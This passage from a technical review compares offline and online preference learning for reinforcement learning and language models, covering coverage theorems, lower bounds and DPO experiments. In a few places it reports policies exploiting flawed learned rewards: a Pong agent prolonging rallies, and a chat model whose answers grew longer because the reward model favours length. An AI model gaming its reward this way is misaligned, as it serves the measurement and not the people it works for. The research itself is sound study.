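The second step replaces the ellipsoid that Zhu and colleagues used, which requires linear scores. Suppose one plan for a visit won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with a standard visit, and another won all four of its comparisons. With ζ = 3, and considering each plan separately, the set includes win rates as low as 0.56 for the first plan and 0.47 for the second. The learner prefers the first plan because its lowest win rate is higher, and this comparison doesn't require features.

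In the third step, the logged trajectories serve as the reference point, like the vector v in Zhu and colleagues' method. This choice also guarantees that the chosen policy is at least as good as the logged behavior if the set contains the true scores. The policy that produced the log has a lead of zero under every score function, so the chosen policy's smallest lead is at least zero.

To come within ε of a target policy, FREEHAND needs a number of comparisons of order

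C_r² κ² log(N/δ)/ε²

where N is the number of distinguishable score functions and κ is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible score difference. C_r measures how much larger an error in the scores can be for the target policy than for typical pairs in the log. If any function of the trajectory could be the true score, C_r² can be as large as the trajectory coefficient, which is about a million in the 20-article example. But if the learner knows that a visit's score is the sum of a separate score for each article, C_r² is only 10, because the log then has to reveal just one difference per step.

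These figures apply when the learner knows how actions change the state. If it doesn't, FREEHAND builds a second confidence set for the transition rules. For this set, the log needs good coverage only of individual steps, since it records every transition separately. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the third step is hard to compute in general. They suggest turning the confidence set into a penalty and alternating between updates to the policy and the scores.

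### When covering each step is not enough

When a log records a reward for every action, pessimistic methods need it to cover only the states and actions of one good policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough when the log records comparisons of trajectories instead, even if a trajectory's true score is the sum of the scores of its steps.

A version of their example has visits of two articles. The old recommender always showed one politics article and one science article, in either order with equal probability. Suppose that one of the following is true:

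- Each politics article is worth 1 point and each science article nothing.
- Each science article is worth 1 point and each politics article nothing.

Every logged visit is worth 1 point in both cases, so either visit in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred, and even an infinite log can't show which case is true. The best visit is two politics articles in the first case and two science articles in the second, and any policy falls at least 1 point short of the best in one of them. Yet the log contains each kind of article half the time at both steps, so the state-action coefficient is only 2. If the site had recorded a reward for each article, a single visit would have been enough to tell the cases apart.

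A second lower bound covers scores that depend on the trajectory as a whole. Suppose one sequence of actions is slightly better or worse than all the others, which are equally good. Only comparisons that include this sequence are informative, so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the trajectory coefficient. FREEHAND's guarantee nearly matches this bound in its dependence on the coefficient and on ε.

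### When it is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that state-action coverage can be enough when the log records only one number per trajectory, an unbiased estimate of its total reward. With C the state-action coefficient of the best policy and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their method needs on the order of

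H⁴C/ε²

trajectories, leaving out logarithms. The method, OPAC, fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. In each round it looks for rewards and long-run values that fit the log reasonably well but make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the logged actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high values.

The two papers are consistent because Ren and Xie assume both that the true score is a sum over steps and that the logging policy depends only on the current state. The second assumption rules out the log in which every visit has one politics and one science article. If the state is just the position in the visit, a recommender can't guarantee one of each without a record of its first choice. If it chose between the topics independently and with equal probability at each step, a quarter of visits would have two politics articles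 and a quarter would have two science articles. One comparison in eight would then be between these two kinds of visit, and would show which topic people prefer.

Ren and Xie's proof uses an inequality from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). Let g be the error in the fitted reward at each step. For any policy π,

(average total of g under π)² ≤ H C(π) × (average squared total of g in the log)

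The factor HC(π) replaces the trajectory coefficient. In the 20-article example, the left side is at most 21 times the average squared total in the log, which is below the inequality's limit of 40 times. The inequality fails for the remembering recommender. If the learner mistakes the first case for the second, its errors cancel in every logged visit, so the right side is zero, but the errors add up to 2 in a visit with two politics articles.

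This result helps little with language models, where the state is all the text so far. The state at the last token contains every earlier choice, so the state-action coefficient at that token equals the trajectory coefficient, and C can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Ren and Xie note that these ratios could be replaced by weaker notions of coverage, which consider only the functions the learner might fit. These are more promising for text because responses share many features.

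### The cost of a single label

Even with good coverage, a learner needs more data when each trajectory has only one label. Ren and Xie prove that any method using such labels needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case, even if C is at most 2 and the environment is deterministic.

Their example has two actions at each step, one of which earns Δ more than the other. The log records random choices between them. Each trajectory's label is H with probability equal to its total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise. One better choice therefore raises the probability of the label H by only Δ/H, and detecting this takes about H²/Δ² trajectories. If the learner can't tell which actions are better, its shortfall is of order HΔ. Setting this equal to ε gives Δ = ε/H and a requirement of about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

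With 20 steps and a target error of 1 point out of 20, the formula gives 160,000 trajectories. If the log recorded a similarly noisy reward at each step, about 1/Δ², or 400, would be enough in this example. Problems with random transitions are harder, and Ren and Xie cite a lower bound for them of H³/ε², or 8,000 here, even with a reward at every step. The example depends on noisy labels. If each label were the exact total, the learner could find the better action at every step from 21 well-chosen trajectories by solving a set of linear equations.

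Ren and Xie extend OPAC to comparisons and describe the guarantee as the same up to constants that depend on the preference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with step rewards between 0 and 1, those constants increase the number of comparisons in the bound by a factor of about 300 for 5 steps and about a billion for 20, again because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. If the judge instead responds to the average reward per step, the factor for 20 steps is about 4,100.

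The amount of data needed is probably much lower than the bound, which assumes the largest possible difference between two trajectories. If each action in the log earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, two 20-step trajectories could differ by as much as 20 points but typically differ by about 3, and comparisons between trajectories that close are still informative.

### When every step has to succeed

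Many tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or a computer program, fail if a single step fails. Ren and Xie prove that learning such tasks from outcomes can take on the order of 2^H trajectories, again with C at most 2.

A lock with a 20-digit binary code illustrates the problem. The log contains random codes and records only whether each one opened the lock. A learner that has never seen a success knows almost nothing, because a code with 19 correct digits fails just like one with none. Comparing two failed attempts is no better, since they are equally bad. Ren and Xie's bound on the learner's average shortfall, measured as a lost probability of success, is

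¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H))

With 100,000 logged attempts, this is still 0.20. Reducing it to 0.125 takes about 262,000 attempts for a 20-digit code and 275 billion for a 40-digit code. If the log marked each digit as right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole code.

The difficulty also depends on who produced the log, and outcome labels are much more useful when that person or system is competent. Suppose an operator enters each digit correctly 95% of the time, so 36% of attempts succeed. Among 1,000 attempts, about 50 have the wrong third digit and none of these succeeds, while about 38% of the others do. That difference in the log is enough to identify the right third digit.

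| Score of a trajectory | Logging policy | What can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over steps | Uses only the current state | State-action coverage |
| Sum over steps | May link choices across steps | Trajectory coverage |
| Any function of the trajectory | Any | Trajectory coverage |
| Product of successes | Random at each step | About 2^H trajectories |

### Comparing single actions

People can also compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues analyse this feedback, assuming that the chance of preferring an action depends on its long-run value if the best policy makes all later choices. For example, when a visitor has just read about politics, an editor might say which of two articles should come next to make the whole visit better.

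This avoids much of the extra data that lopsided comparisons require. For example, if a visit can be worth anywhere from 0 to 20 points but a single choice changes its value by at most 2, the factor κ² in the guarantee is about 90 instead of about 2 × 10¹⁷. The log has to cover the states that the best policy visits, and in those states it has to compare the best action with each alternative often enough. If the best action always leads by a clear margin, the number of comparisons needed grows only like 1/ε.

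Zhan and colleagues' method for this case fits the values and picks the action with the highest one, without pessimism. The drawback is that the judge has to foresee consequences. An editor who judges only the next article's appeal would teach the policy to show the lurid story that drives the visitor away.

A computer can sometimes estimate how a step will turn out. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* considers learners that can check final answers or complete a partial trajectory many times. For any policy, such a learner can estimate how much better an action does than the policy's average choice from the same state, and the paper proves that these differences can serve as labels for individual steps. Estimating them requires new samples but no further human judgements.

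### What exploration can change

Now suppose that a wrong digit in the lock leads to a dead end the learner can recognise. A log of random attempts is still almost useless, because only one in a million reaches the end. But a learner that chooses its own attempts can repeat the digits that worked and test the next one. Each failure reveals one digit, so the learner opens the lock within 21 attempts.

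In 2021, Xiao, Lee and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. If someone has to choose the logging policy without knowing anything about the environment, then even the best choice needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H)/ε²

trajectories in the worst case, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Learners that choose actions as they learn need only a number that is polynomial in S, A and H. In single decisions, by contrast, a log that samples all actions equally can be nearly as good as active exploration.

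To gain this advantage, the learner has to seek out states it hasn't reached before, not just sample from its current policy. If it gets a useful label only when the lock opens, its policy gets no useful updates before the first success, and on-policy data look just like the random log. The learner also has to be able to tell when it has reached a new state. If the lock gives no sign of progress until the last digit, an online learner can do little better than try one code after another.

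Ren and Xie cite an online algorithm that learns from outcome labels. When the score is a sum, the amount of data it needs is polynomial in H. This amount depends on the coverage of the best possible log rather than the existing log.

### KL penalties and random transitions

When actions have deterministic outcomes, a KL penalty with weight β limits compounding. If the total reward is at most H, the best policy under the penalty gives no trajectory more than e^(H/β) times its probability under the reference model. With 20 steps, H = 20 and β = 20, this factor is only about 2.7 for the whole trajectory.

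The argument fails when transitions are random. The best policy multiplies an action's probability by e^((Q−V)/β), where V is the value of the current state and Q is the expected value after taking the action. When outcomes are deterministic, these factors largely cancel along a trajectory, because the value expected after one action is the value of the next state. When outcomes are random, an action can lead to a state with a lower value than expected. This can happen repeatedly, leaving an extra factor each time, and multiplying the limits for the individual steps gives a bound as large as e^(H(H+1)/β). With H = 20 and β = 28, that bound is about 3 million, compared with about 2 without randomness.

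*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* gives a much better bound by using the fact that long runs of bad luck are rare. If something happens with probability p under the best policy, its probability under the reference model is at least

e^(−c₁H/β) p^(1 + c₂H/β)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. For illustration, set both to 1 and let β = 2H. An event with a 1% probability under the best policy is then at most 16 times rarer in the log, and a one-in-a-million event at most about 1,600 times rarer. The log may represent very unlucky trajectories poorly, but these contribute little to the average.

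When β is at least 1.4H, a log from the reference model is enough for a pessimistic learner without a separate coverage assumption, and the amount of data needed is polynomial in 1/ε. Such a strong penalty leaves limited room for improvement, because the best policy never gives an action more than about twice its reference probability.

The paper also gives a lower bound for data with a given state-action coefficient C. When C is at least 4 and ε is small, the number of samples any learner needs is at least of order

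KCH³/(ε max{ε, β})

where K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the average length of a trajectory. With K = 100, C = 4, H = 20 and ε = 1, this is about 114,000 for β = 28 and 3.2 million for β of 1 or less, ignoring constants. The pessimistic method matches the bound up to logarithms for β of at least 1.4H when the log samples state-action pairs independently.

Pessimism still matters when the penalty is weak. The paper constructs problems where the log covers the best policy well, but a learner that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty loses a constant fraction of H because one state has a very large number of rarely tried actions. This can happen when β is below roughly H/ln n, which is about 1.4 for 20 steps and a million samples. The pessimistic learner avoids this loss. All of these results assume that the log records a reward at each step, so learning from comparisons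 could be harder.

### Games and control tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in 2017, includes the best-known early test of fixed comparisons in a sequential problem. Their system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from comparisons of short clips, and normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one variant, they gathered all the comparisons at the start, so the reward model never received labels for the new behavior the policy kept producing.

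This variant did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A plausible explanation is that clips of a beginner contain many examples of missing the ball but few of skilled attacks. The experiment shows the harm from old labels separately from the harm from old trajectories, because the agent could still play new games. However, the method had no pessimism, so the experiment doesn't show how well a more careful learner could have used the same comparisons.

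In fully offline control tasks, the learner cannot try out actions in the environment. Methods usually fit a reward for each step to a small set of comparisons, use it to label a much larger log of trajectories, and then train a policy on that log. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can fail through stitching, or joining parts of different logged trajectories.

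In the paper's example, each trajectory starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The log contains 1→3→5, 1→4→6, 2→4→5 and 2→4→6. The best trajectory from state 1 is 1→3→5. But if the fitted reward for moving from 4 to 5 is 3 instead of its true value, 2, the learner prefers 1→4→5, which is not in the log. Ordinary pessimism about rare actions may not prevent this, because the log contains both moves.

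State-action coverage is also valuable because of stitching, which lets a learner find an all-serious visit in a log that contains only mixed ones. The result is trustworthy only if the fitted rewards are accurate enough. FREEHAND accounts for errors in the rewards by considering the worst ones that the comparisons allow, but this is hard to compute.

Tu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard called DTR. It trains a network to reproduce logged actions given the total fitted reward that followed them, so that setting a high target reward produces actions from the better trajectories. The policy mostly imitates the log at first, but training puts steadily more weight on estimated long-run values, which lets the policy combine some parts of different trajectories while staying near the logged behavior. DTR also averages the outputs of several reward models after putting them on a common scale.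 Tu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on public benchmarks. These tests compare ways of using a fixed log, so they don't measure how much new comparisons would have helped.

### Conversations with several turns

Within one response from a language model, adding a token has a deterministic result, but transitions in a conversation are also random because nobody can predict exactly what the user will say next. A clumsy first answer can lead to a confused question that the log doesn't contain.

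A common shortcut is to train the model on only the last response in each logged conversation. The model then learns to continue conversations whose earlier turns came from another model, but in use it has to continue its own. In 2024, Gao, Zhan and colleagues addressed this mismatch with REFUEL. This method has the current policy converse with a simulated user, then produces two continuations from a randomly chosen turn. It trains the policy to predict the difference in their later rewards. Every update therefore uses states that the policy itself reaches.

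REFUEL outperformed DPO and REBEL in these simulated conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with it also did better in long conversations than a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had not been trained with it. These results support the idea that distribution shift across turns matters, but a language model played the user and a reward model supplied the scores. Real users may react differently to a poor answer, and some will leave.

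## How large the gap is in language-model experiments

On AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark used in several of the experiments above, the measured gap ranges from 30 points in favour of new comparisons to 7 points in favour of the log. Part of this spread comes from the choice of log. Some logs hold the starting model's responses, which become outdated only as training proceeds, while others hold responses from other models, which may be better or worse than those of the model in training. The experiments also differ in how often they draw new pairs. Some draw them after every update, while others draw a single batch from the starting model.

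### The first comparisons

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with DPO both offline and online. The offline run used existing human preferences between other models' responses. In the online run, the current policy generated two responses at every step, and a larger PaLM 2 model labeled the better one. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time and the offline model's 8%, with ties for the rest. They also preferred the online model on helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%).

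The two runs differed in who supplied the labels as well as in where the responses came from. A four-way test on summaries helps separate these differences by adding two models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model fitted to human judgements in one case and AI judgements in the other. Raters picked online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and the two added models 6% and 3%. Both added models had learned from fresh responses, so in this test neither fresh responses nor AI judgements produced a visible gain without fresh labels. A run of 12,000 updates with 128 pairs each needs about 1.5 million fresh labels, which would take people about 25,600 hours at a minute per label.

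Other work from 2024 compared DPO with PPO, which samples new responses but uses no new preference labels. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example of DPO failing that is much like Song and colleagues'. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* examined the effects of the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts separately. According to Li and Khashabi, PPO's advantage in that paper was largest in school mathematics, and the two methods were about equal on general knowledge. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy sampling and a loss that lowers the probability of bad responses both help. DPO has such a loss whether its data are fixed or on-policy.

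### Refreshing the pairs during training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the training pairs were refreshed. A separate copy of the model generated the responses, and they updated this copy after every training step, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. The version with no updates is offline DPO on responses from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In every version, a program that checks final answers labelled the mathematics pairs, and a fixed reward model labelled the chat pairs. Refreshing the pairs therefore provided new responses and new labels, but from the same labellers.

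They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model answered 47.4% correctly. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7% and fully online DPO to 58.7%. Refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9%, and GRPO gave 58.1%. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the last three results are indistinguishable, but their lead over offline DPO is fairly clear.

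The gap was much larger for chat, where training used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Offline DPO raised the starting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3% to 53.2%, while online DPO raised it to 83.1%. On most of the paper's measures, offline training improved the model about half as much as online training did.

Periodic refreshing achieved most of the remaining gain, though not on every measure. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, offline DPO scored 38.2. The score was 43.0 when refreshing every 10 steps, 49.8 every 5 steps, and 50.4 after each step. Refreshing every 100 steps made chat training unstable. Waiting longer between refreshes lets the generating copy answer all the prompts for the next interval in parallel. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* had earlier proposed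 a similar arrangement, in which a model generates new samples while the learner trains on previous ones.

Two details of the set-up probably favour online training. In mathematics, the refreshed versions also updated the reference model, so the KL penalty kept the policy near a recent version of itself. In the offline run, the penalty kept the policy near the starting model. Without the reference updates, online training tended to collapse into very short answers. In chat, every version kept the original reference model, but training went through the 1,000 prompts 48 times (1,500 steps of 32 prompts each). The online run trained on responses from an improved policy on each pass, while the offline run trained only on the starting model's responses. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the harm from overtraining by choosing the best checkpoint on held-out prompts.

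Some of the gain in chat may also be narrow. With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained online on chat beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 6 points on Arena-Hard. Its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also grew longer during training, because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores.

### When the log does better

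Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether logged or on-policy pairs work better depends on the model and on how much preference training it has had. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds, using about 61,000 pairs per round. In each round the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a log of several models' responses, or from the model as it stood at the start of the round, so the on-policy runs got new responses and labels only once per round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair.

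In the first round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 from its own pairs and 3.1 from the log. But Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model previously trained only to imitate good answers, gained 5.6 points from its own pairs and 12.7 from the log. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with the log.

After a round on the log, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3.0 from more training on the log. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes good answers, so it learns more from varied responses by others. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it writes well enough to learn more from high-quality responses, including its own. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on the log first and its own pairs second, but 22.2% in the reverse order.

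Zephyr was also trained on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effect of the type of response from the effect of its source. Llama's responses were better than the log's, with a GPT-4 judge preferring them to the log's winners 59% of the time. They were also less varied, meaning that the model in training rated the two responses in a pair more similarly. At the start, Zephyr gained only 5.4 points from Llama's pairs, about as much as from its own. After a round on the log, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's pairs and 12.5 from its own, so another model's responses gave about two-thirds of the on-policy gain.

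Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing whether to train a model on pairs of its own responses or on pairs from the log. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two of the model's responses with two from the log. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the model should be trained on its own pairs. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training. The starting models' responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2.

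The test picked the better source in 22 of 24 cases, across all five models with DPO and three of them with another loss, SLiC-HF. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the three weakest models never won more than 10% of the time, and many of their differences are within the noise of an 805-prompt benchmark. In one of the two failures, Zephyr's responses won 58% of PairRM's comparisons after a round of training on its own pairs, but Zephyr still learned more from the log. A GPT-4 judge gave those responses a win rate of only 46%, so the test may have failed because PairRM was wrong about their quality. In the other failure, Llama-3 trained with SLiC-HF on the log and then on its own pairs, and its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, a collapse that did not occur with DPO.

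### Logs from stronger models

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested logs written by a much larger model. They sampled five responses to each prompt, either from the model in training or from Qwen2.5-72B, and used a reward model to select the best and worst as a pair. For a version of Mistral-7B with little post-training, training on Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher win rate than training on the model's own. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for Zephyr, but Zephyr is itself a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, so the agreement doesn't show that the result holds for other kinds of model.

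For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had more post-training, the models' own pairs were better by 1.2 and 2.6 points. The choice of stronger model could make a larger difference. Gemma reached 68.4% with its own pairs, 65.9% with pairs from Llama-3.3-70B, 65.8% with Qwen's and 57.2% with Athene-70B's. It did best, at 71.9%, when Qwen generated the first few tokens of each response and Gemma generated the rest. The comparison with on-policy training slightly favours this combined method, because Wang and colleagues tuned its training settings but took those for on-policy training from earlier work.

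*CroCo* (2026) tested the opposite case by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. The gains were at most 1.7 points, and often none. *CroCo* attributes the gap to whether a model wrote the responses itself, not to their quality. A log from a smaller model cannot establish this, because its responses may also be of lower quality.

Li and Khashabi found almost no overall gap on UltraFeedback. When they repeated the comparison on another dataset, HelpSteer2, on-policy pairs led by 0.5 points for Tulu 3 and 0.3 for Llama 3.1. Sun and colleagues found a much larger lead of 6.3 points for the previous version of Llama, even though both groups used UltraFeedback prompts and sampled from the starting model. One difference is that Sun and colleagues used a labelling model with 0.4 billion parameters, while Li and Khashabi used one with 27 billion. Details like this may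 affect the result as much as the source of the responses does.

### The quality of the preferred responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the winning and losing responses directly. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Tulu 3 on different pairs. When the loser was always the worst response, changing the winner from the fourth-best response to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, changing the loser from the second-best response to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. Improving the winner added almost 11 points, which is more than most of the gaps between logged and on-policy pairs.

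On-policy data did not make up for poor preferred responses. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as the rejected responses in 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

They also studied a form of online DPO in which a fixed set of good responses always wins and the current policy supplies only the losers. For one pair, the update is proportional to

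σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

where r̂ is the score implied by the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. When β is small, the factor in front is close to ½. The average of ∇log π(y_l | x) over responses drawn from π is zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. What remains is mainly the gradient for imitating the winners. In the experiment, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% and plain imitation 35.8%. Fresh responses therefore add little if they serve only as losers against a fixed set of winners.

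Improving the on-policy responses has had a modest effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) added a step that improves the sampled responses in each round of online DPO. Models trained with this step beat those trained without it in 52.4% of comparisons after one round and 54.1% after two. Higher-quality responses also don't guarantee more improvement. Zephyr initially learned less from Llama's responses than from those in the log, even though a judge rated Llama's higher.

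### What else could account for the gap

Each row of the table compares two versions of the same model, one trained with DPO on fixed pairs and the other on new pairs. The first row gives the share of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. The Math500 row gives accuracy, and the other rows give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a GPT-4 model unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Model | Source of fixed pairs | New pairs drawn | Fixed | New |
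|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, human raters | PaLM 2-XS | Other models | Every step | 8% | 64% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | Llama 3.1 8B | Starting model | Every step | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Starting model | Every step | 53.2% | 83.1% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, GPT-4o judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Starting model | Every step | 39.4% | 62.8% |
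| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Several models | Once | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Several models | Once | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Several models | Once | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Phi-2 | Several models | Once | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Several models | Once | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Once | 46.9% | 48.1% |
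| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-72B | Once | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Athene-70B | Once | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| Li and Khashabi, HelpSteer2 | Tulu 3 8B | Several models | Once | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| Li and Khashabi, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Several models | Once | 24.8% | 25.1% |

The largest gaps come from experiments that drew new pairs throughout training. But continual sampling also takes more computation and can provide many more distinct pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using on-policy data. The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment. In Sun and colleagues' second round, the advantage of on-policy pairs for Llama-3 grew from 6.3 to 16.7 points, but by then the on-policy run had used twice as many distinct pairs as the run that used the log twice.

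Online methods can also need more training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC required significantly more epochs, so they would compare less favourably at equal compute. Generating new data is especially resource-intensive for agents that carry out long tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) instead trained a research agent on about 21,000 fixed pairs of complete attempts, all sampled from the agent's own starting model.

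Label quality could explain part of Guo and colleagues' result, since people labelled the log and a model labelled the new pairs. It probably doesn't explain the gap in mathematics, where the same program checked the answers in both runs. In the remaining experiments, both kinds of pair had the same type of automatic label, so these results are weak evidence about what would happen with human labels.

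The choice of judge affects the size of the gap more than its direction. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, replacing the GPT-4 judge with GPT-4o reduced the gap from 30 to 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 22 to 12 on Arena-Hard. In the table, only Guo and colleagues' result comes from human raters.

Results also depend on how far each policy has moved from the reference model. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compared DPO on a fixed log with GRPO, which used new responses and a learned reward. As DPO's KL divergence from the reference model grew, its predictions of held-out preferences kept improving, but its win rate against that model peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the range tested, but at the same low KL divergence, DPO's was higher. A developer who wants only a small change from the reference model might therefore do better with the fixed log, even if online training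 would do better in a longer run.

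## Why the gap exists: competing explanations

An advantage for online training is easy to explain when people or a strong model judge the new responses, because their judgements add information that the log lacks. It is harder to explain when a reward model fitted to the log supplies the labels, because both methods then depend on the same judgements. Guo and colleagues found no advantage in this second case when they tested it on summaries, but Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a clear one in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* and tested five possible explanations.

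### Five explanations put to the test

Tang and colleagues used a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters to simulate human judgement and relabel four public logs. The offline learner trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online learner trained on two fresh responses per prompt from its current policy, labelled by a smaller preference model that had been fitted to the same pairs. Both learners used the IPO loss and started from the same 770-million-parameter model. The golden model then compared their responses with those of a strong fixed policy.

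The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. This happened even though Tang and colleagues tried many training settings offline and only one online.

The first possible reason is that an online learner sees a wider range of responses. To test this, an offline learner trained on every pair from an online run, about 128,000, in random order, since the original order would simply repeat the online run. On most tasks, it did little better than a learner trained on the original fixed log. Chatbot Arena conversations were a possible exception, since training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training there. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the pairs only have to come from roughly the current policy.

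Training on better responses did not close the gap either. In another log, the policy from the end of an online run generated both responses in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. An offline learner trained on this log improved only slightly on the starting model and performed far worse than the policy that generated the data.

Another possible explanation was that offline policies are worse at ranking responses. IPO and DPO train a policy to rank pairs, and the policy ranks higher whichever response has gained more probability relative to the reference model. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the logged pairs correctly. The online policies ranked less than half correctly, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

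A policy can get better at ranking responses without getting better at generating them, because ranking depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a policy generates each of two logged responses 1% of the time, and training lowers the winner to 0.1% and the loser to 0.01%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but 1.89 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which may be worse than both. Tang and colleagues found that the logged winners became less likely in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

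One experiment tested whether the loss was responsible for the gap by replacing IPO with "Best-of-2", which imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still outperformed offline training on two of three tasks. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training.

Larger policies did not remove the gap. Increasing policy size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters brought training on the shuffled pairs closer to online training on two of three tasks, but the gap for the original log narrowed more slowly.

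Having logged responses close to the starting model's did help. Tang and colleagues built logs from the responses of the starting model and of online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. Pairing the starting model's responses with the 800-step policy's worked better than pairing the 800-step policy's with the 4,000-step policy's. The original log, whose responses the starting model had learned to imitate, was also hard to beat.

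A likely reason for the gap is that learning from a comparison of two very rare responses hardly affects what a policy generates. If the starting model gives each of two responses once in a million times, changing the odds between them from 1:1 to 3:1 changes only one in two million of its responses. If it gives each of them 20% of the time, the same change in odds affects 10% of its responses.

### Whether this contradicts the coverage theorems

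Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage cannot convincingly explain the gap, while the theorems of Song and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues make coverage central. But Tang and colleagues' experiment varied which responses the learner saw, whereas the theorems depend on how well the data cover particular policies.

The guarantee for losses like DPO and IPO requires data that covers every policy the offline learner might reach. The shuffled pairs cover the policies that the online learner passed through, but not every policy that the offline learner might reach. The log generated by a strong policy has a similar weakness. It covers one good policy well, which is enough for a learner that is pessimistic or imitates the log, but IPO is neither pessimistic nor imitative. The Best-of-2 result fits this account because the Best-of-2 loss does imitate the log.

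The theorems also describe the policy with the lowest loss on a given set of pairs, and that policy is the same regardless of their order. Any effect of order must therefore come from the training process, which these theorems do not cover. Kim and colleagues assume that the true judge labels each new batch. Tang and colleagues' online learner never had such labels, so their experiment does not test that theorem.

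### Judging may be simpler than generating

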